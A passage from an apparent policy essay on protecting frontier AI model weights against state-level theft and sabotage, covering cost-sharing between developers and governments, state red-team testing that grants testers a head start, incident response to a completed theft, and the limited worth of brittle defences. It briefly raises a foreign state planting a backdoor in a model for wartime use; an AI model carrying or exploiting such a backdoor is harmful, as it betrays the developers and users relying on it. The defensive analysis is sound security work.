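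The three views conflict over spending less than their supporters' arguments suggest. Every SL5 system needs the basic measures, and a deterrence strategy mostly requires government officials' time. A developer can pay for designs and pilot sites while it finishes SL3. The hard choice is whether to commit to a full-scale secure site, and the pilots and tests should have produced better evidence by the time the developer has to make it.

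### Who should pay

Developers bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they have too little reason to prevent it. They can have even less reason to prevent sabotage. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, and the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition further discourages spending on security. IFP (2025), the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, called the industry's underinvestment a market failure, because a developer that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind its competitors.

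Governments can also supply things that companies can't buy, such as counterintelligence and secure military sites. *AI Security Priorities* lists several ways to share the cost. A government could pay for shared facilities, cut taxes for companies that invest in security, or promise to buy from developers that reach a verified level. It could also set the same minimum rules for every developer, so that following them doesn't put anyone at a competitive disadvantage.

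Grants and tax cuts may pay for security that a company would have bought anyway. Rules avoid that, but companies may do only what the wording requires. A government promise to buy pays only for results, but someone has to verify them, and it gives little incentive to a developer that doesn't need government customers.

Developers could reasonably pay for all security up to SL3, since criminals and insiders threaten their own business, and share the cost above that with the public. Nevo suggests that the government own the most secure facilities and run them with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger AI centre in the US Department of Commerce with its own high-security computing. Public ownership would give taxpayers something for their money, but it would also let the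 government control who could use a company's best model, so some developers might prefer to pay for their own site.

Funding also has to continue until the work is finished, because a half-finished secure building protects nothing. A five-year programme will extend past the end of at least one US presidential term, but *AI Security Priorities* points out that government contracts with industry often run for more than 20 years, which suggests that long commitments are possible.

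### Testing at a state's level

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Companies can hire red teams that imitate criminal groups and some state groups, but no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Nevo wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and attempts to deceive staff.

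Those agencies may not want to use up their best zero-days on a test. *AI Security Priorities* describes a way to test without them, by giving the testers what a state would eventually have obtained. The testers might start with an employee's login, full plans of the system, entry to the building, or the position inside the network that a zero-day would have gained them.

Giving the testing team a head start would also help the developer estimate the numbers in the second sum. In an ordinary test, a team that can't get through the first layer never reaches the others. If the team starts past that layer, it can find out whether the remaining layers hold and whether one flaw defeats them all.

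The same agenda suggests giving developers two weeks to fix urgent problems and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by another test. It also calls for rules for deciding when a patch isn't enough. That decision should depend on how the defence failed. If the testers got through slowly, and each improvement delayed them further, the developer should pay for more improvements of that kind. If a single flaw defeated the whole defence, the developer should pay for a new design, because patching that flaw would leave the system just as exposed to the next one.

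A developer that chooses and pays its own testers can limit what they are allowed to try. Government testers are an alternative, modelled on nuclear regulation. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors working full-time at every reactor site. But government testers have a conflict of interest too. An intelligence agency that found a flaw in widely used software might want to keep it secret for use in its own operations, so the rules should require it to report everything it finds.

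### Planning for a theft that succeeds

RAND's 2024 study called planning for the harm from stolen weights important but left it out of scope. *AI Security Priorities* places plans for responding to AI security incidents third in its published cost-effectiveness list. Its suggestions include rehearsing a model theft and deciding in advance who has the authority to shut systems down.

Most of the emergency steps it describes, such as cutting off access or restoring an earlier copy of the model, help against sabotage or a theft in progress, but they can't bring back weights that have already been stolen.

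A plan for a completed theft therefore needs other measures. The developer would have to work out what the thief took and replace every key the thief might hold. It should tell the government what the model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer should also give software makers access to it so they can fix those flaws before the thief exploits them. It should decide beforehand whom to inform, because a company in a crisis can easily find reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about its 2023 forum breach.

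Such planning could be worth the money. The expected harm is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it does. In the third sum, halving the chance per operation cuts the overall chance from 64 to 39 percent, which reduces the expected harm by just under 40 percent. A plan that halved the damage would reduce the expected harm by 50 percent, whichever route the thief used.

If a state stole a model and used it in secret, few recovery plans could halve the damage, and none can start until the developer notices the theft. Money for recovery should therefore go first to detecting theft and keeping records of what left the network.

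### Whether fragile defences deserve any money

The usual argument for brittle defences is that they keep out weaker attackers, though one could argue that a developer worried about states should spend nothing on them, because a state will eventually find the flaw. Suppose criminals carry out 45 independent operations with a 2 percent chance of success each, and a state carries out five with a 20 percent chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. A brittle defence that stops every criminal but never stops the state lowers this to 67 percent, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the danger in place.

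A brittle defence can be worth a modest price if nothing else already stops the same attackers. But its value may not last. Once free software such as Artex includes the method that defeats the defence, criminals can use that method too, and the defence no longer filters out anyone. A developer should therefore be reluctant to pay for a brittle defence that would take several years to justify its cost.

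Brittle defences do the most harm when a developer uses them to justify dropping other protection. For example, *AI Security Priorities* presents confidential computing as a way for developers to run closed models on customers' own servers or on internet providers' equipment. That may be safe enough for models that a state has little reason to steal. But a leading model run this way would lose the protection of a guarded building, which confidential computing can't replace.
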